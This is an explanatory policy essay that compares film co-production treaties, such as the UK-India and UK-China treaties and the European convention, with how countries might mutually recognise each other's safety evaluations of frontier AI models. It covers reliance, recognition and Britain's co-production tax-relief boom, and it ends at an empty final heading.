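# Mutual Recognition of AI Safety Evaluations, Compared with Film Co-production Treaties

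## What is being compared: national films and recognised AI evaluations

Under an official film co-production treaty, a film made jointly by producers from two countries counts as a national film in both. Many European countries have signed such treaties, as Cabrera Blázquez, Cappello and colleagues (2018) describe in *The legal framework for international co-productions*, an overview from the European Audiovisual Observatory. Similarly, under a treaty on the mutual recognition of AI safety evaluations, each country would accept the other's tests of an advanced AI model as meeting some of its own rules. No such treaty appears to be in force as of December 2026.

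A producer in London and a producer in Mumbai might finance, make and own a film together. Under a treaty between Britain and India, in force since 2008, the authorities of both countries must approve the film (Foreign and Commonwealth Office, *Film Co-Production Agreement*, 2011). Each country then treats it as a national film for the purposes of any benefit it gives to such films.

A developer in San Francisco might give a new AI model to the UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, before releasing it. The Trump administration had asked developers such as OpenAI and Anthropic not to share new models with the institute before release, but it has dropped that request, according to The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain's testing of AI models* (2026), which cites the Telegraph. If the model is powerful enough, the developer must also comply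 with California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53). Ziosi and colleagues (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, argue that the way California implements that law will matter around the world. California is a state and could not sign a treaty itself, but the developer would be in the same position with any second country that had its own law. No treaty sets how much the British tests count under the other law, however thorough they are.

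### Films, models and tests

Cabrera Blázquez and colleagues use "co-production" for any audiovisual work with more than one producer, provided that each producer owns part of it; a company that only puts in money does not qualify. An official co-production is a film that producers in two or more countries make, and that the authorities approve, under a treaty between those countries. HMRC's *Co-productions*, a page from the British tax authority, defines the term in roughly the same way. Approval gives the film national status, the legal standing of a domestic film, and with it access to subsidies, tax relief and quotas. Cabrera Blázquez and colleagues say this is usually the main reason for co-producing. Each state names a competent authority to take decisions under the treaty.

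A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models of its time. Laws need a more precise definition, and each uses its own. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* compares state and international rules and finds that they share core requirements for developers to assess dangerous capabilities, reduce the risks and publish how they do so, but differ in what they govern. A model can therefore be covered by one country's law but not by another's, and where the law doesn't cover it, there is no requirement for a foreign test to satisfy. In *Policy Alignment on AI Transparency*, written in 2024 for the non-profit Partnership on AI, Howell and Ifayemi argued that governments should agree early on which models their rules cover, because that would make it easier to agree on the rest.

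An evaluation is a structured test of what a model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. An evaluator might set the model a series of hacking tasks, or try to get it to give instructions it is supposed to withhold. The result depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators make to bring out a model's full ability with prompts, tools and added training. A model that fails a task at first may pass it with a better prompt and extra software.

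The purpose of the test also matters. UK AISI's February 2026 paper *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* reports that an international network of government testing bodies agrees evaluators should decide what they are evaluating for before they start. That purpose determines whether they test the model at its best or as people will ordinarily use it, so two competent evaluations of one model can report different scores without either being wrong. By July 2026 the network had guidance on making evaluations comparable. According to UK AISI, it covers both the settings under which a model produces its answers and the criteria for scoring them.

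Developers evaluate their own models, and outside firms and non-profit groups evaluate them too. Key AI companies have committed to giving these outside evaluators access to their operations, but Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (2026) raises the question of how to ensure that the results are useful. Governments also test advanced models through bodies known here as AI safety institutes, whatever their official names. Britain and the United States set up the first ones in 2023. Eleven jurisdictions now have an institute or something like it, according to *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap*, a 2026 article on the OECD's AI policy site. The American body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), has voluntary testing arrangements with Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and xAI, and since June 2026 the US government has also run a classified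 benchmarking process, according to CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards*.

An approval requirement is a rule that a developer must satisfy before releasing a model or as a condition of releasing it. Such rules include duties to test and report, as well as anything resembling a licence. A release decision is a decision by a government or the developer that a model may go out to users. It is distinct from the test results behind it, so two governments could see the same score on the same hacking test and still disagree about release, perhaps because one has weaker computer networks to protect or tolerates less risk.

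### What can cross a border

An authority that wants to use a completed evaluation of an AI model from another country could receive that work in any of four forms.

| What crosses | What it looks like for a frontier model | What the receiving authority takes on trust |
|---|---|---|
| Raw test data | Transcripts of the model's answers, logs, scores | The evaluators tested the right model and left nothing out of the record |
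| Written assessment | A report on what the results mean, for example how much help the model would give an inexperienced hacker | All of that, and the evaluators' choice of tests, their elicitation and their reading of the results |
| Certificate | A statement that the model, or the developer's way of working, meets a stated requirement | All of that, and the competence of the certifying body and the fit between the foreign requirement and the domestic one |
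| Decision | A ruling that the model may be released | All of that, and the foreign government's view of how much risk is acceptable |

A receiving authority needs more trust to accept a foreign decision than to accept foreign data, because it makes fewer of the judgements itself. With raw transcripts, its experts can rescore the results and reach their own conclusions. With a report, they can question the reasoning, even if they cannot rerun the tests. A certificate may state little more than that the model passed. It is the product of conformity assessment, the regulators' term for testing, inspection or certification that shows whether something meets a stated requirement, and it is only as good as that requirement. Accepting a foreign release decision requires still more trust, because the foreign government has also decided how much danger the public should bear in return for a useful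 product, a judgement that is as much political as technical.

The order is only a tendency. A narrow certificate, such as one stating that a developer has restricted access to the model's files, can require less trust than a broad report on whether the model is dangerous.

Secrecy is a further complication, because raw data, such as transcripts, requires the least trust in foreign judgement but tends to reveal the most. An authority that does not yet trust a foreign evaluator will want the transcripts most, but may be the last to get them. UK AISI lists what evaluators should share among the network's open questions, since openness about methods can make it easier for others to reproduce a worrying capability. Medical device regulators face a milder form of the problem. IMDRF's *Playbook for Medical Device Regulatory Reliance Programs* (2026), guidance from an international forum of those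 regulators, says that test protocols and data may be trade secrets and advises authorities to share only what the other side needs for its decision.

### Reliance, recognition and joint decision

What an authority receives is distinct from what it binds itself to do with it. The regulation of medicines and medical devices has the most developed vocabulary for this distinction.

Reliance means using another authority's work as evidence while still making one's own decision, as a doctor does when she looks at a scan from another hospital and then makes her own diagnosis. WHO (2021) defines reliance as giving "significant weight" to someone else's assessment, and adds that the relying authority remains responsible for its decisions. Singapore's regulator works this way with medical devices. If a foreign regulator on its list has already approved a device, the manufacturer sends proof of that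 approval and a summary of the technical documents, and the Singaporean review is shorter. The regulator can still ask for more information or refuse the device.

Recognition goes further, because the authority accepts the foreign result as sufficient and does not assess the matter again. It can be one-sided. For example, a country may let tourists drive on their home licences even if their governments don't do the same for its drivers. Australian law names foreign regulators whose approvals can support an application to sell a medical device in Australia, and IMDRF classes this as recognition. In practice the distinction is not always clear, because the Australian regulator still audits some of these applications and every device must meet Australian requirements.

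Mutual recognition is an arrangement in which each state accepts the other's tests, certificates or decisions as meeting its own rules, as when two countries honour each other's driving licences. Australia has such an agreement with Britain, separate from its list of foreign regulators. Britain accepts, without further review, some certificates that the Australian regulator issues to Australian manufacturers, and Australia accepts some certificates from British bodies. These agreements are slow to make because, as WHO explains, the two sides must first examine each other's regulatory systems and show that they are equivalent. Similar rules on paper are not enough, since two countries could have nearly identical AI laws while one had no evaluators whom the other would trust. Howell and Ifayemi distinguish the alignment of rules from the alignment of institutions, and close alignment of institutions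 is what can allow each to recognise the other's functions.

In a joint decision, neither side can go ahead without the other. The film treaty between Britain and India requires a joint decision, at least at the approval stage, because a film gets no status under the treaty unless both authorities agree. Both countries decide about the same film, without relying on each other's judgement, and then recognise it by treating it as national. This is quite different from one government accepting a test that another has already finished, and the difference affects how much a treaty on AI could borrow from the film treaty.

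Joint work is also different from a joint decision. Medicines regulators sometimes assess an application together, dividing the technical parts among themselves and sending the manufacturer a single list of questions, but each then decides independently. In a joint evaluation of an AI model, bodies from two or more countries plan and carry out the work together, and each country can still make its own decision. For example, Korea and Singapore have jointly tested whether AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own, leak data. This did not in itself commit either government to a common view on whether to allow the release of such agents.

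### Why the question arises

Repeated testing takes developers time and money. If each country runs its own evaluation, a company has to arrange access, answer questions and perhaps wait each time, for tests that may largely overlap. *A five-step roadmap to closing the AI evaluation gap* argues that standardised evaluations that vary little between regions could reduce this burden, even if testing is compulsory in some countries and voluntary in others. It suggests that newcomers to the market would also benefit, which is plausible because a small company has fewer people to spare for a second round of tests.

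Governments have their own reason to be interested. According to UK AISI's account of the network's discussions, evaluators have limited money, people and time. They already have to choose what to measure, and an institute that repeats a sound foreign test has fewer experts left for something nobody has tested. Health regulators adopted reliance for the same reason. WHO encourages national authorities to use each other's output where they can and to concentrate on work no one else can do, such as monitoring the local market.

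But dropping a test removes a check. How much that matters depends on how good the tests are, and AI tests are still unreliable. The roadmap article cites the 2026 *International AI Safety Report*, the work of more than a hundred experts, which found that current techniques often fail to predict how a model performs in the real world. A second team might catch what the first missed, but probably only if it used different methods. Recognition can also spread mistakes, since a faulty evaluation accepted by five countries weakens oversight in all five. Governments looking for common ground may also settle on the lowest common denominator, a danger Howell and Ifayemi raise about documentation rules.

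If film authorities approve a co-production that they should have refused, some public money goes to the wrong film. A wrong conclusion about a frontier model could leave people in both countries exposed to a danger that neither government has noticed. Could a treaty let one country's evaluation of a frontier model count toward another country's approval requirements, much as a co-production treaty lets one film count as national in two countries? If so, should the second country recognise the data, the assessment, the certificate or the decision itself?

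## How a treaty makes one film national in two countries

Producers in London and Mumbai who want their film to count as national in both countries need both governments to approve it. Britain and India signed their co-production treaty in December 2005 and agreed an annex with the detailed rules before the treaty came into force nearly three years later. In the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, the treaty's seven articles fill a few pages, and most of what a producer needs to know is in the annex.

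### Two applications and one approval

The producers apply to the competent authority of each country, which is the Ministry of Information and Broadcasting in India and the Department for Culture, Media and Sport in Britain. The British department takes advice from the British Film Institute (BFI), which wants applications at least four weeks before principal photography, the main period of filming, begins. Each authority can publish its own guidance on how to apply and how it will use its discretion.

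Both authorities check the film against the same general requirements, including those on money, work, staff and language. Each also decides for itself whether the film brings "appropriate cultural benefits" to its own country, a term the treaty does not define. A love story set in both Leeds and Lucknow might satisfy both authorities, but one set entirely in Lucknow could satisfy the Indian ministry and leave British officials unsure how it benefits Britain.

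Both authorities must approve the film, so if they disagree at any stage, it gets no co-production status. The treaty provides no casting vote or outside panel, and if the two governments dispute what the treaty means, they must settle it by negotiation. The authorities agree on how they will make joint decisions, and they can attach conditions to an approval only jointly.

Besides national treatment, approval lets the producers import equipment temporarily without paying duty, and lets people working on the film enter and stay if they comply with immigration law. The film has a single nationality only at international festivals. The country whose producers put in more money may claim it there. If the shares are equal, the country with which the director is more closely associated may claim it.

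The film's national status begins with the approval for most purposes, but for tax it begins only when the film is complete, meaning ready to be copied and shown to the public. The delay makes sense because the authorities approve a plan, and the finished film may depart from it. If filming in London overran, for example, the British share of the cost could rise above the treaty's limit. The contract between the producers therefore has to divide any overspending so that the film stays within the rules. It must also settle who bears the costs if the authorities refuse final approval, or if one country bans the finished film from cinemas, which the treaty does not prevent.

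The producers can later lose the approval if either authority comes to believe that they gave false or misleading information, that they broke a condition or that the film does not bring the required benefits. The annex does not make clear whether that authority can withdraw the approval alone or needs the other to agree. Either government can terminate the treaty with six months' notice, but a film keeps its benefits if it has its approval and filming has begun by the time the treaty lapses, as long as the producers finish it within a year.

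### What each side must contribute

The treaty would be easy to abuse if a producer could give a film a second nationality by adding a partner in name only. In its explanatory report on a similar European treaty, the Council of Europe (2017) reasons that a film should have a country's nationality only if cast and crew from that country have really taken part in making it. Most of the contribution rules in the UK-India treaty's annex serve the same purpose.

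British producers and Indian producers must each provide between 20% and 80% of the production cost. The shares of all producers from one country count together, and payments in kind count as well as cash. The film-making work that benefits each country must be roughly in proportion to the money its producers put in. No more than 20% of the cost may go on goods and services from countries other than Britain, India and the members of the European Economic Area, or EEA (the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway). The people making the film must be nationals or residents of Britain, India or the EEA, and the work must take place in the producers' own countries.

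Other rules apply to the producers. Each must have offices and staff in its home country and take an active part throughout, including in planning and decisions. No two co-producers may have the same owner. A film can have at most four co-producers, and they cannot drop out or bring in others after they apply.

The authorities can agree to relax most of these rules for a particular film, but they cannot relax the 20% and 80% limits if all the producers are British or Indian.

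Suppose the film costs £10 million, with £7 million from the British producer and £3 million from the Indian one. Both shares are within the limits, so the film can qualify. About £7 million of the work should benefit Britain and about £3 million India. If the script calls for scenes in Dubai, the producers can spend up to £2 million on goods and services there, provided both authorities agree to the location. If they spend the full £2 million, the remaining £8 million should be split in roughly the same ratio, about £5.6 million for Britain and £2.4 million for India.

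With an 85/15 split, the film does not qualify. The Indian producer's £1.5 million is £500,000 below the minimum, and the British producer's £8.5 million is £500,000 above the maximum. If the Indian producer contributed £500,000 more and the British producer £500,000 less, the film would just qualify.

They could instead bring in a partner from France, which has co-production treaties with both countries. Each country's share of such a film must normally be between 20% and 60%, but the authorities can agree to accept as little as 10%. If they agreed, the film could qualify with 60% from Britain, 15% from India and 25% from France. The printed annex presents these limits as rules for films whose producers are all British or Indian, but this looks like a drafting error because the same paragraph sets a share for the third country.

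The annex allows a minority producer to contribute only money. When the only producers are British and Indian, that contribution must be 20% to 25% of the film's cost, and the majority producer must take part in making the film. On a budget of £10 million, the Indian producer could put in £2.5 million without any matching work in India. At £3 million, the ordinary rule on proportion would apply.

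The producers also have to track which spending counts for what, because money that counts toward the treaty share does not always earn tax relief. BFI's guide *Why Co-Produce?* (2019) explains that the fees of British staff count as British for the treaty even if they work abroad. For British tax relief, only what the film uses or consumes in the UK counts, regardless of nationality. The *Guidelines of the Incentive Scheme for Production of Foreign Films in India* (2024), from India's Ministry of Information and Broadcasting, provide a refund of some of the cost of Indian goods and services, and also cover residents of India who work elsewhere. Here is one possible budget for the 70/30 film.

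| Spending | Cost | Treaty share it counts toward | Support it could attract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filming in London with a British crew | £4.0 million | British | UK tax credit |
| Editing and visual effects in London | £2.2 million | British | UK tax credit |
| British crew's fees for filming in Mumbai | £0.8 million | British | None |
| Filming in Mumbai with an Indian crew | £2.6 million | Indian | Indian refund |
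| Indian actor's fee for scenes in London | £0.4 million | Indian | UK tax credit or Indian refund, depending on which producer pays |

The £800,000 for the British crew in Mumbai raises the British contribution to £7 million, but neither country refunds any of that £800,000. The actor's fee, by contrast, could qualify under either scheme. However, the producers can't simply move costs to whichever country offers the best support. HMRC's *Overview and definitions* says that each producer should bear the spending for which it is ultimately responsible, and that the tax authority may disregard costs arranged to increase the credit.

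A 70/30 film gives Britain more than twice as much work as India. The treaty allows this for a single film, but across all approved co-productions the two governments must keep a general balance between the work that benefits each country. The treaty sets no figure or period for this balance. If either government sees an imbalance, the two may agree on measures to correct it. BFI's *Screen industries take centre stage during UK prime minister's India visit* (2025) reports that the Indian company Yash Raj planned to make three films in Britain from early 2026. These would affect the balance only if both authorities had approved them as co-productions.

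Under the annex, the producers must also have shot at least 90% of the footage specially for the film. They can make it in languages including English, British minority languages and any language or dialect of India, but there must be one version with English dialogue, dubbing or subtitles and another in an Indian language. The credits and publicity must describe it as a co-production between the two countries.

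### Effect in British and Indian law

The treaty binds the two governments, but a British company claims tax relief under British legislation. The *Films Act 1985* therefore allows an Order in Council (a legal order that ministers draw up and the monarch approves) to treat films as British if their producers make them in line with a treaty. The *Films Co-Production Agreements Order 1985* did this for treaties with France, Italy, West Germany, Canada and Norway. A film that complied with one of these treaties counted as British even if it did not meet the ordinary requirements. *The Films Co-Production Agreements (Amendment) Order 2015* replaced the existing list of partners with a list of twelve, including India. Britain can therefore give effect to a new film treaty by adding the partner to the list, without a new Act of Parliament.

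To count as British, a film ordinarily has to score 18 of 35 points on a cultural test. It can earn up to 18 for its setting, characters, story and language, 4 for its contribution to British creativity, heritage or diversity, 5 for work done in Britain and 8 for the people who make it. A Hindi film set in India, with an Indian story and Indian characters, would get nothing in the first category and could score at most 17, but it could still qualify as British under the treaty.

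The treaty also makes it easier for the British producer to claim. Under the cultural test, a British company has to be responsible for making the film from beginning to end, according to ScreenUK's *Why Co-Produce?*, a guide for foreign producers. In an official co-production, HMRC requires only that the British company make an effective creative, technical and artistic contribution, so it can claim even if the overseas producer does more of the work.

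The company still needs a British certificate, and HMRC's *Qualifying productions* warns that asserting that a film is an official co-production is not enough. The culture secretary certifies films on the BFI's advice. Before the film is complete, the producer can get an interim certificate, which confirms that the film will be British if it turns out as planned and lets the company claim credits during production. The company must then apply for a final certificate, and if it does not get one it must repay the credits, unless it has abandoned the film. If the culture secretary finds that a film should not have been certified, she must revoke the certificate, and the law normally treats it as never having had effect. A company that disagrees can go to the High Court.

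A lot of money can depend on a film's national status. According to ScreenUK, the standard rate of the British film credit is 34%, worth 25.5% of qualifying spending after tax. For films that cost up to £15 million and meet further conditions, the rate is 53%, or about 40% after tax. To qualify for the credit, a film must have at least 10% of its core costs in Britain.

In India, the ministry refunds up to 30% of a film's qualifying Indian spending, capped at 300 million rupees. The 70/30 film could receive at most £900,000. The Indian producer must apply within four weeks of getting co-production status and claim the final payment within 90 days of completing the film. The scheme has a fixed annual budget and pays applicants in the order they apply, so a film with national status can still miss out.

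To receive Indian money for a live-action film, the producer also has to give the Indian film office documents showing that both India and the partner country have granted co-production status. If the partner is Britain, the producer therefore needs British approval as well as Indian approval.

### How the European convention differs

A treaty between two countries does not suit a film with partners in several. The Council of Europe, an organisation of European states that is separate from the EU, drew up a convention for such films in 1992 and later opened a revised version for signature (Council of Europe, 2017). The revised version covers films with producers from at least three of the countries that have joined it. Two of those countries can also use it if they have no treaty with each other. Britain signed the revised version in June 2021, according to ScreenUK. The 1992 version remains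 in force, and the BFI requires producers to use a version that is in force in every country taking part.

The revised convention allows smaller shares than the UK-India treaty does. When a film has producers from three or more countries, each may provide between 5% and 80% of the cost. The 1992 minimum was 10%, which producers in countries with weak film industries often could not raise for an ambitious film. The Council of Europe says its members lowered the minimum so that those producers could gain experience and contacts on bigger productions.

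Where the convention takes the place of a two-country treaty, each producer's share must be between 10% and 90%, so a film with an 85/15 split could qualify. But a country can reduce or refuse its support if its producer's share is below 20%, so the film might count as national in the 15% producer's country and still get no public money there.

The convention also has more room for partners who contribute only money. They can provide 10% to 25% of a film's cost if the majority producer makes a real technical and artistic contribution and the film helps to promote cultural diversity. For example, a Norwegian producer could pay 20% of the cost of a film set entirely in a Greek village without having to press for a Norwegian actor whom the story did not need. The Council of Europe did not want such films to become common, and authorities have to approve them case by case. The contract must also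 share the film's income among the producers, so that a bank which takes no part in the risks and profits cannot pose as a producer.

The convention uses a points system to decide whether a film is European enough. A fiction film needs 16 of 21 points, which are awarded for people and places from the member countries. The director is worth four points, the scriptwriter and the lead actor three each, and the place of editing and other post-production one. The points can come from any member country, so one country could supply most of them. The authorities can also accept a lower score after consulting each other. Under a separate rule, each producer's technical and artistic contribution should still be in proportion to the money it invests.

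The convention is stricter about balance between countries than the UK-India treaty. If a country finds that, over a reasonable period, it has put more into co-productions with another country than it has got out, it may withhold approval from the next film until the balance is restored, without the other country's consent. A producer could therefore be refused co-production status because of other producers' films.

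The convention also protects each producer's access to the finished film. Under Article 7, the contract must give all the producers joint ownership of the film and name an agreed place for the master, the first completed version. Each producer must have free access to the master and a right to make copies from it. A Portuguese producer with a 10% share could prepare a version for Portugal without asking the French majority producer to release the material. The UK-India treaty has a similar rule, but it also lets the producers choose to have a copy each instead of jointly owning one master.

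### The order in which authorities decide

Under the convention, the producers first apply for provisional status, and their documents must be available to the other countries' authorities at least a month before shooting. They submit a synopsis, a budget, a financing plan, a list of what each country will contribute, and their contract or a short version of it. The authorities then share the application with one another. The authority for the minority producers may not approve the film until it has received the opinion of the authority for the majority producers. When the film is complete, the authorities examine the final script, the costs and the actual contributions before granting final status.

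This order prevents a minority country from approving a film before the country with the largest stake has given its opinion. Suppose a film gets 60% of its money from France, 25% from Belgium and 15% from Portugal. The Belgian and Portuguese authorities have to wait for the French opinion, but they do not have to follow it. An authority with few staff might in practice rely heavily on the French review. It would still have to give or refuse its own approval, because the convention requires approval from every country where a co-producer is based.

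The UK-India annex has no such order, but it leads to the same kind of decision, in which neither state simply accepts the other's ruling. Britain and Canada took this approach in 1975, when they agreed that their authorities would approve co-productions "acting jointly", in the words of Telefilm Canada's *Films Co-production Agreement*. The Council of Europe says that under its own convention, a film gets a certificate of origin from each co-producing country rather than a single certificate.

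Film treaties therefore do not reduce the number of assessments, and a film made under the convention may need three or more. Producers accept this because a second approval gives them access to a second country's benefits. An AI developer, by contrast, would want a treaty on evaluations mainly to avoid repeated tests.

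## What co-production treaties leave to each country

Britain and India jointly grant national status to a co-production, but each can still ban the film from public exhibition. Under Article 2(9) of their treaty, in the text that the Foreign and Commonwealth Office published, approval does not oblige the authorities in either country to allow the film to be shown publicly. Each country's decision on whether to allow this is the closest thing in film to a release decision about an AI model.

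### Permission to show the film

The clause is common. Britain's treaty with China, also published by the Foreign and Commonwealth Office, has it in almost the same words. Telefilm Canada, which recommends co-productions for certification in Canada, lists the terms that producers' contracts must contain under each treaty. Its *Necessary Provisions in a Coproduction Agreement Under the Treaty with Algeria* requires the contract to acknowledge that treaty benefits do not bind either country to permit exhibition, and to set out what happens if one country bans the film or its export to a third country. The list for Germany contains the same two requirements. The list for the United Kingdom omits the acknowledgement but still requires the contract to fix each producer's liability if any of the countries involved withholds permission to show the film.

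Canada has treaties or memorandums with 60 countries, according to RDV Canada's *Coproduction guide 101*, so these three are a small sample. But Algeria, Germany and Britain are very different film markets, which suggests the clause is standard drafting rather than a response to one strict censor.

The treaties leave producers to decide how to share the loss from a ban. Suppose a British producer invests 70% and an Indian producer 30% in a film that they expect to earn £4 million from Indian cinemas, and India bans it. If the contract gives each producer the income from its own country, the Indian producer loses the whole £4 million. If they share all income in proportion to their investment, the British producer loses £2.8 million and the Indian producer £1.2 million. The UK-India treaty gives neither producer a way to challenge the ban.

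Each country still classifies and censors films itself, partly because the authorities first approve a co-production before it is shot, while a classifier needs to watch the finished film. The authorities also look mainly at who is making the film and where the money goes, which reveals little about whether it suits a particular audience. The treaty between Britain and India does have one rule on content, which bars films that advocate violence, are blatantly pornographic or openly offend human dignity. A brutal thriller could satisfy that rule and still get an adults-only rating in Britain and a demand for cuts in India.

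### Benefits, guarantees and balance

The treaty between Britain and India creates no subsidy. A co-production gets nothing from a government that doesn't support its own films, and either government could abolish its tax credit for all films without breaking the treaty. The treaty with China explicitly limits tax benefits to co-productions that meet the criteria for domestic films.

Canada also separates the two steps, so a project must be recognized as a co-production before its producers can seek financing. They may also get higher fees from Canadian broadcasters, which must show a minimum amount of Canadian programming. But Mondaq's *International treaty co-productions with Canada*, a guide for producers, warns that the level and type of public support depend on the treaty and on each government's rules. The European convention, for example, lets a country cut its support when its producer's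 share is small.

Approval doesn't guarantee that the producers are reliable either. Under paragraph 24 of the annex to the UK-India treaty, the governments and their competent authorities make no "representation, warranty or endorsement" about a co-producer and accept no liability for losses from making a film. A London bank lending to the Mumbai producer therefore can't treat British approval as evidence that the producer is solvent, and it has no claim against either government if the production collapses. The authorities do check the producers, but only to make their own decision. The later treaty with China has no such disclaimer, but it doesn't make the governments responsible for producers.

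Governments also keep some power to correct an imbalance in co-productions. Under the UK-India treaty, both governments must agree on any remedy, while under the European convention, one country can withhold approval by itself. The treaty between Britain and China falls between the two. The governments assess the balance across all approved co-productions over the previous three years, and either may then impose temporary extra requirements without the other's consent. It must first notify the other in writing, give reasons, consult and revise its published guidance. The extra requirements apply only to applications for provisional approval, so they can't change the rules for a film already past that stage.

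### Britain's tax-relief boom

In the early 2000s, British officials found that a treaty's minimum contribution did little to keep out partners who joined on paper only. Under a tax rule called Section 48, investors could claim relief on a film's whole budget, wherever the producers spent it, as Screen Daily reported. Producers shared in the tax saving through sale and leaseback, in which investors bought the film, claimed the relief and leased the film back to them. Only films with a certificate from the culture department qualified for this arrangement, according to Mondaq's *UK releases new co-production guidelines*. If a £10 million Canadian film spent £2 million in Britain and got a certificate, its investors could claim relief on the full £10 million.

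Some producers did not spend even the £2 million on film-making. *Heyday of Canada/U.K. film production ending*, in the Canadian trade magazine Playback, reports a British complaint that producers were using legal and financing fees to reach the 20% minimum. Danny Chalifour of Telefilm Canada confirmed that this had happened in some cases but did not want to generalise. Screen Daily described cases in which the British spending was reportedly little more than a large fee to the local producer and financier. The department also complained that British audiences rarely got to see the films.

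The department tightened its guidelines in response. From January 2004, a film made with Canada had to spend at least 40% of its budget in Britain, double the previous minimum. In July the minimum for films made with France, Italy, Denmark or Iceland rose from 30% to 40%, according to 4NI's *Film industry welcomes co-production treaty increase* (2004). Producers had to use an auditor who had not advised them on the structure of the deal, and the auditor could not finish the report before the film was complete. *New UK co-production guidelines*, a summary by the law firm Swan Turton, adds that the department would stop accepting reports from auditors who were repeatedly unclear or inaccurate. The department also began to ask for extra proof when producers' fees exceeded 10% of a film's production spending.

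None of this required a change to the treaty with Canada, because the department treated the new minimum as administrative policy. Canada accepted it only as a temporary measure, subject to a joint review in early 2005. Playback's *Brits impose 40% spend rule* reports that the two countries had made 56 projects together the previous year, so Canadian producers had a lot to lose. Telefilm nevertheless conceded that Canada had gained more from the treaty than Britain. Arnie Gelbart, a Montreal producer, blamed the British for setting up a bad system and then refusing to fix it in any other way.

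Britain later changed the tax relief itself. Goldberg (2004) explained in *New Arrangement for Tax Relief for British Films* that the government had decided that Section 48 relief would end in July 2005. By 2008, relief was tied to spending in Britain instead of the total budget. The UK Film Council, then the government's film agency, counted the official co-productions that received final British certificates before and after these changes in its *Statistical Yearbook* (2009).

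| Year of certificate | Co-productions | Total investment | Spending in Britain | British share of investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1998 | 16 | £60 million | £23 million | 38% |
| 2000 | 22 | £95 million | £38 million | 40% |
| 2002 | 56 | £462 million | £132 million | 29% |
| 2004 | 99 | £1,178 million | £443 million | 38% |
| 2005 | 106 | £877 million | £337 million | 38% |
| 2006 | 68 | £460 million | £183 million | 40% |
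| 2007 | 56 | £357 million | £123 million | 34% |
| 2008 | 7 | £40 million | £31 million | 78% |

The number of co-productions rose more than sixfold between 1998 and 2005, then fell by more than 90% in three years. The British share of the investment fell only to 29% during the boom, and it had recovered by 2004, probably too early for the new guidelines to have affected many finished films. This suggests the worst abuses were limited to some of the films. An average of 38% can include one film that did most of its work in London and another that spent money there only on lawyers.

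The effect of the guidelines is hard to separate from that of the tax change. A film gets its final certificate after completion, so many of those certified in 2005 must have begun under the old rules. Production figures respond sooner, and Cineuropa reports that the value of British co-productions fell from £145.6 million in 2004 to £90.5 million in 2005. It attributes the fall in activity mainly to stricter certification and uncertainty about future tax incentives. But the steepest drop in certificates, from 56 to 7, came after the relief stopped covering money spent abroad. Many producers seem to have wanted British nationality for their films mainly because of the relief, and to have lost interest when a small British share earned little of it.

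The change also deterred real partners. Producers could no longer claim relief on British crews' work abroad. John Woodward, the UK Film Council's chief executive, complained that the relief "stifles UK filmmakers from building international film partnerships". Britain certified fewer than half as many co-productions in 2008 as in 1998, before the boom, and Screen Daily (2009) reported only three so far that year. Purely domestic production did not suffer in the same way. In 2008, 97 films qualified as British without a treaty, about as many as in 2007.

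Because of suspicions about padded accounts, the BFI still requires an accountant's report before a film can get its final certificate as an official co-production.

### China's import quota

In China, the main attraction of co-production status is access to cinemas. Liu (2012), in *Time for 'Action!' on co-produced films*, reported that the country was importing 34 foreign films a year for cinema release, but that co-productions were exempt from the quota and counted as domestic films. *IP and Film*, a UK government factsheet for British companies, confirms that the quota does not apply to official joint productions. Cinemas must also give domestic films at least two thirds of annual screening time under a law in force since March 2017, according to China Justice Observer (2016).

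China counts a film made with a foreign company as domestic only if it is a joint production. The *China-International Film Co-Production Handbook* (2014), which the Motion Picture Association, the American studios' trade body, wrote with China's co-production agency, distinguishes three arrangements. In a joint production, Chinese and foreign companies invest together, make the film together and share the profits and risks. In an assisted production, the foreign company pays a Chinese partner for locations, equipment and labour. In an entrusted production, it pays a Chinese company to make the whole film to its specification. Assisted and entrusted productions enter China as imports, even if they were filmed there with Chinese workers.

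In return, a joint production has to go through China's content review. The Chinese partner submits the full script in Chinese to the provincial authorities and the co-production agency, and the national regulator makes the final decision. The finished film goes through the same review, and producers need new approval to change it after getting a screening permit. Foreigners may make up no more than two thirds of the main cast. The *Measures for the Administration of Chinese-Foreign Cooperative Film Production*, which the regulator, SARFT, issued in 2003 and replaced the following year, also required joint films to contribute to social stability and respect the customs and beliefs of China's ethnic groups.

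Under the 2004 rules, a joint production may not be shown inside or outside China until it has a Chinese screening permit. A British producer who co-produces a film to avoid the quota may therefore have to wait for Chinese officials to approve it before opening it in London.

The treaty between Britain and China includes the usual clause that neither country has to permit exhibition, but in China a film gets final co-production status only when the regulator grants its public screening permit. The exemption from quotas depends on that final status, so a film that fails the regulator's content review loses both its Chinese release and its standing as a Chinese film. It might also lose its British benefits under the treaty, because both authorities have to agree to final approval. The treaty is not entirely clear on this, since Britain notifies its own producer separately.

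Access to such a large market gives foreign studios a reason to add a Chinese partner in name only. In August 2012 Zhang Pimin, deputy head of the film regulator, complained about American stories with a small Chinese element and one Chinese actor. Zhang called films with little or no Chinese investment "pseudo-co-productions" (Yu 2012, in *Moving Pictures*) and announced stricter reviews. The Chinese side should provide at least a third of the money, Chinese actors should play major roles, and some scenes should take place in China. China Daily reported an estimate that fewer than half of existing co-productions were genuine.

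These complaints concerned films made with American studios. The handbook lists eleven Chinese film treaties, none with the United States, so the regulator was enforcing China's own rules and had no foreign authority to consult. Zhang did not name the films. Liu pointed out that *Cloud Atlas*, *Looper* and *The Expendables 2* each had a single Chinese actress in a supporting role, but neither Liu nor Yu reported that any of them had lost its status. The announcement is evidence that officials intended to act, and it alone may have made studios more careful.

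Zhang also had a commercial motive. Domestic films were earning only 30% of box-office revenue, and Zhang said that unqualified co-productions were pushing them out of the market. Zhang admitted at the same event that officials had been keeping space for Chinese films in July and August, so it is hard to tell how much of the new strictness was aimed at sham partnerships and how much at competition from Hollywood. According to Yu, the regulator had not yet set a formal minimum for investment or for the number of Chinese actors. Officials could therefore reject a partner who had used fees to meet a percentage, as some producers had done in Britain, but they could also reject a genuine partnership whose film was likely to be too popular.

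## What countries require of frontier models

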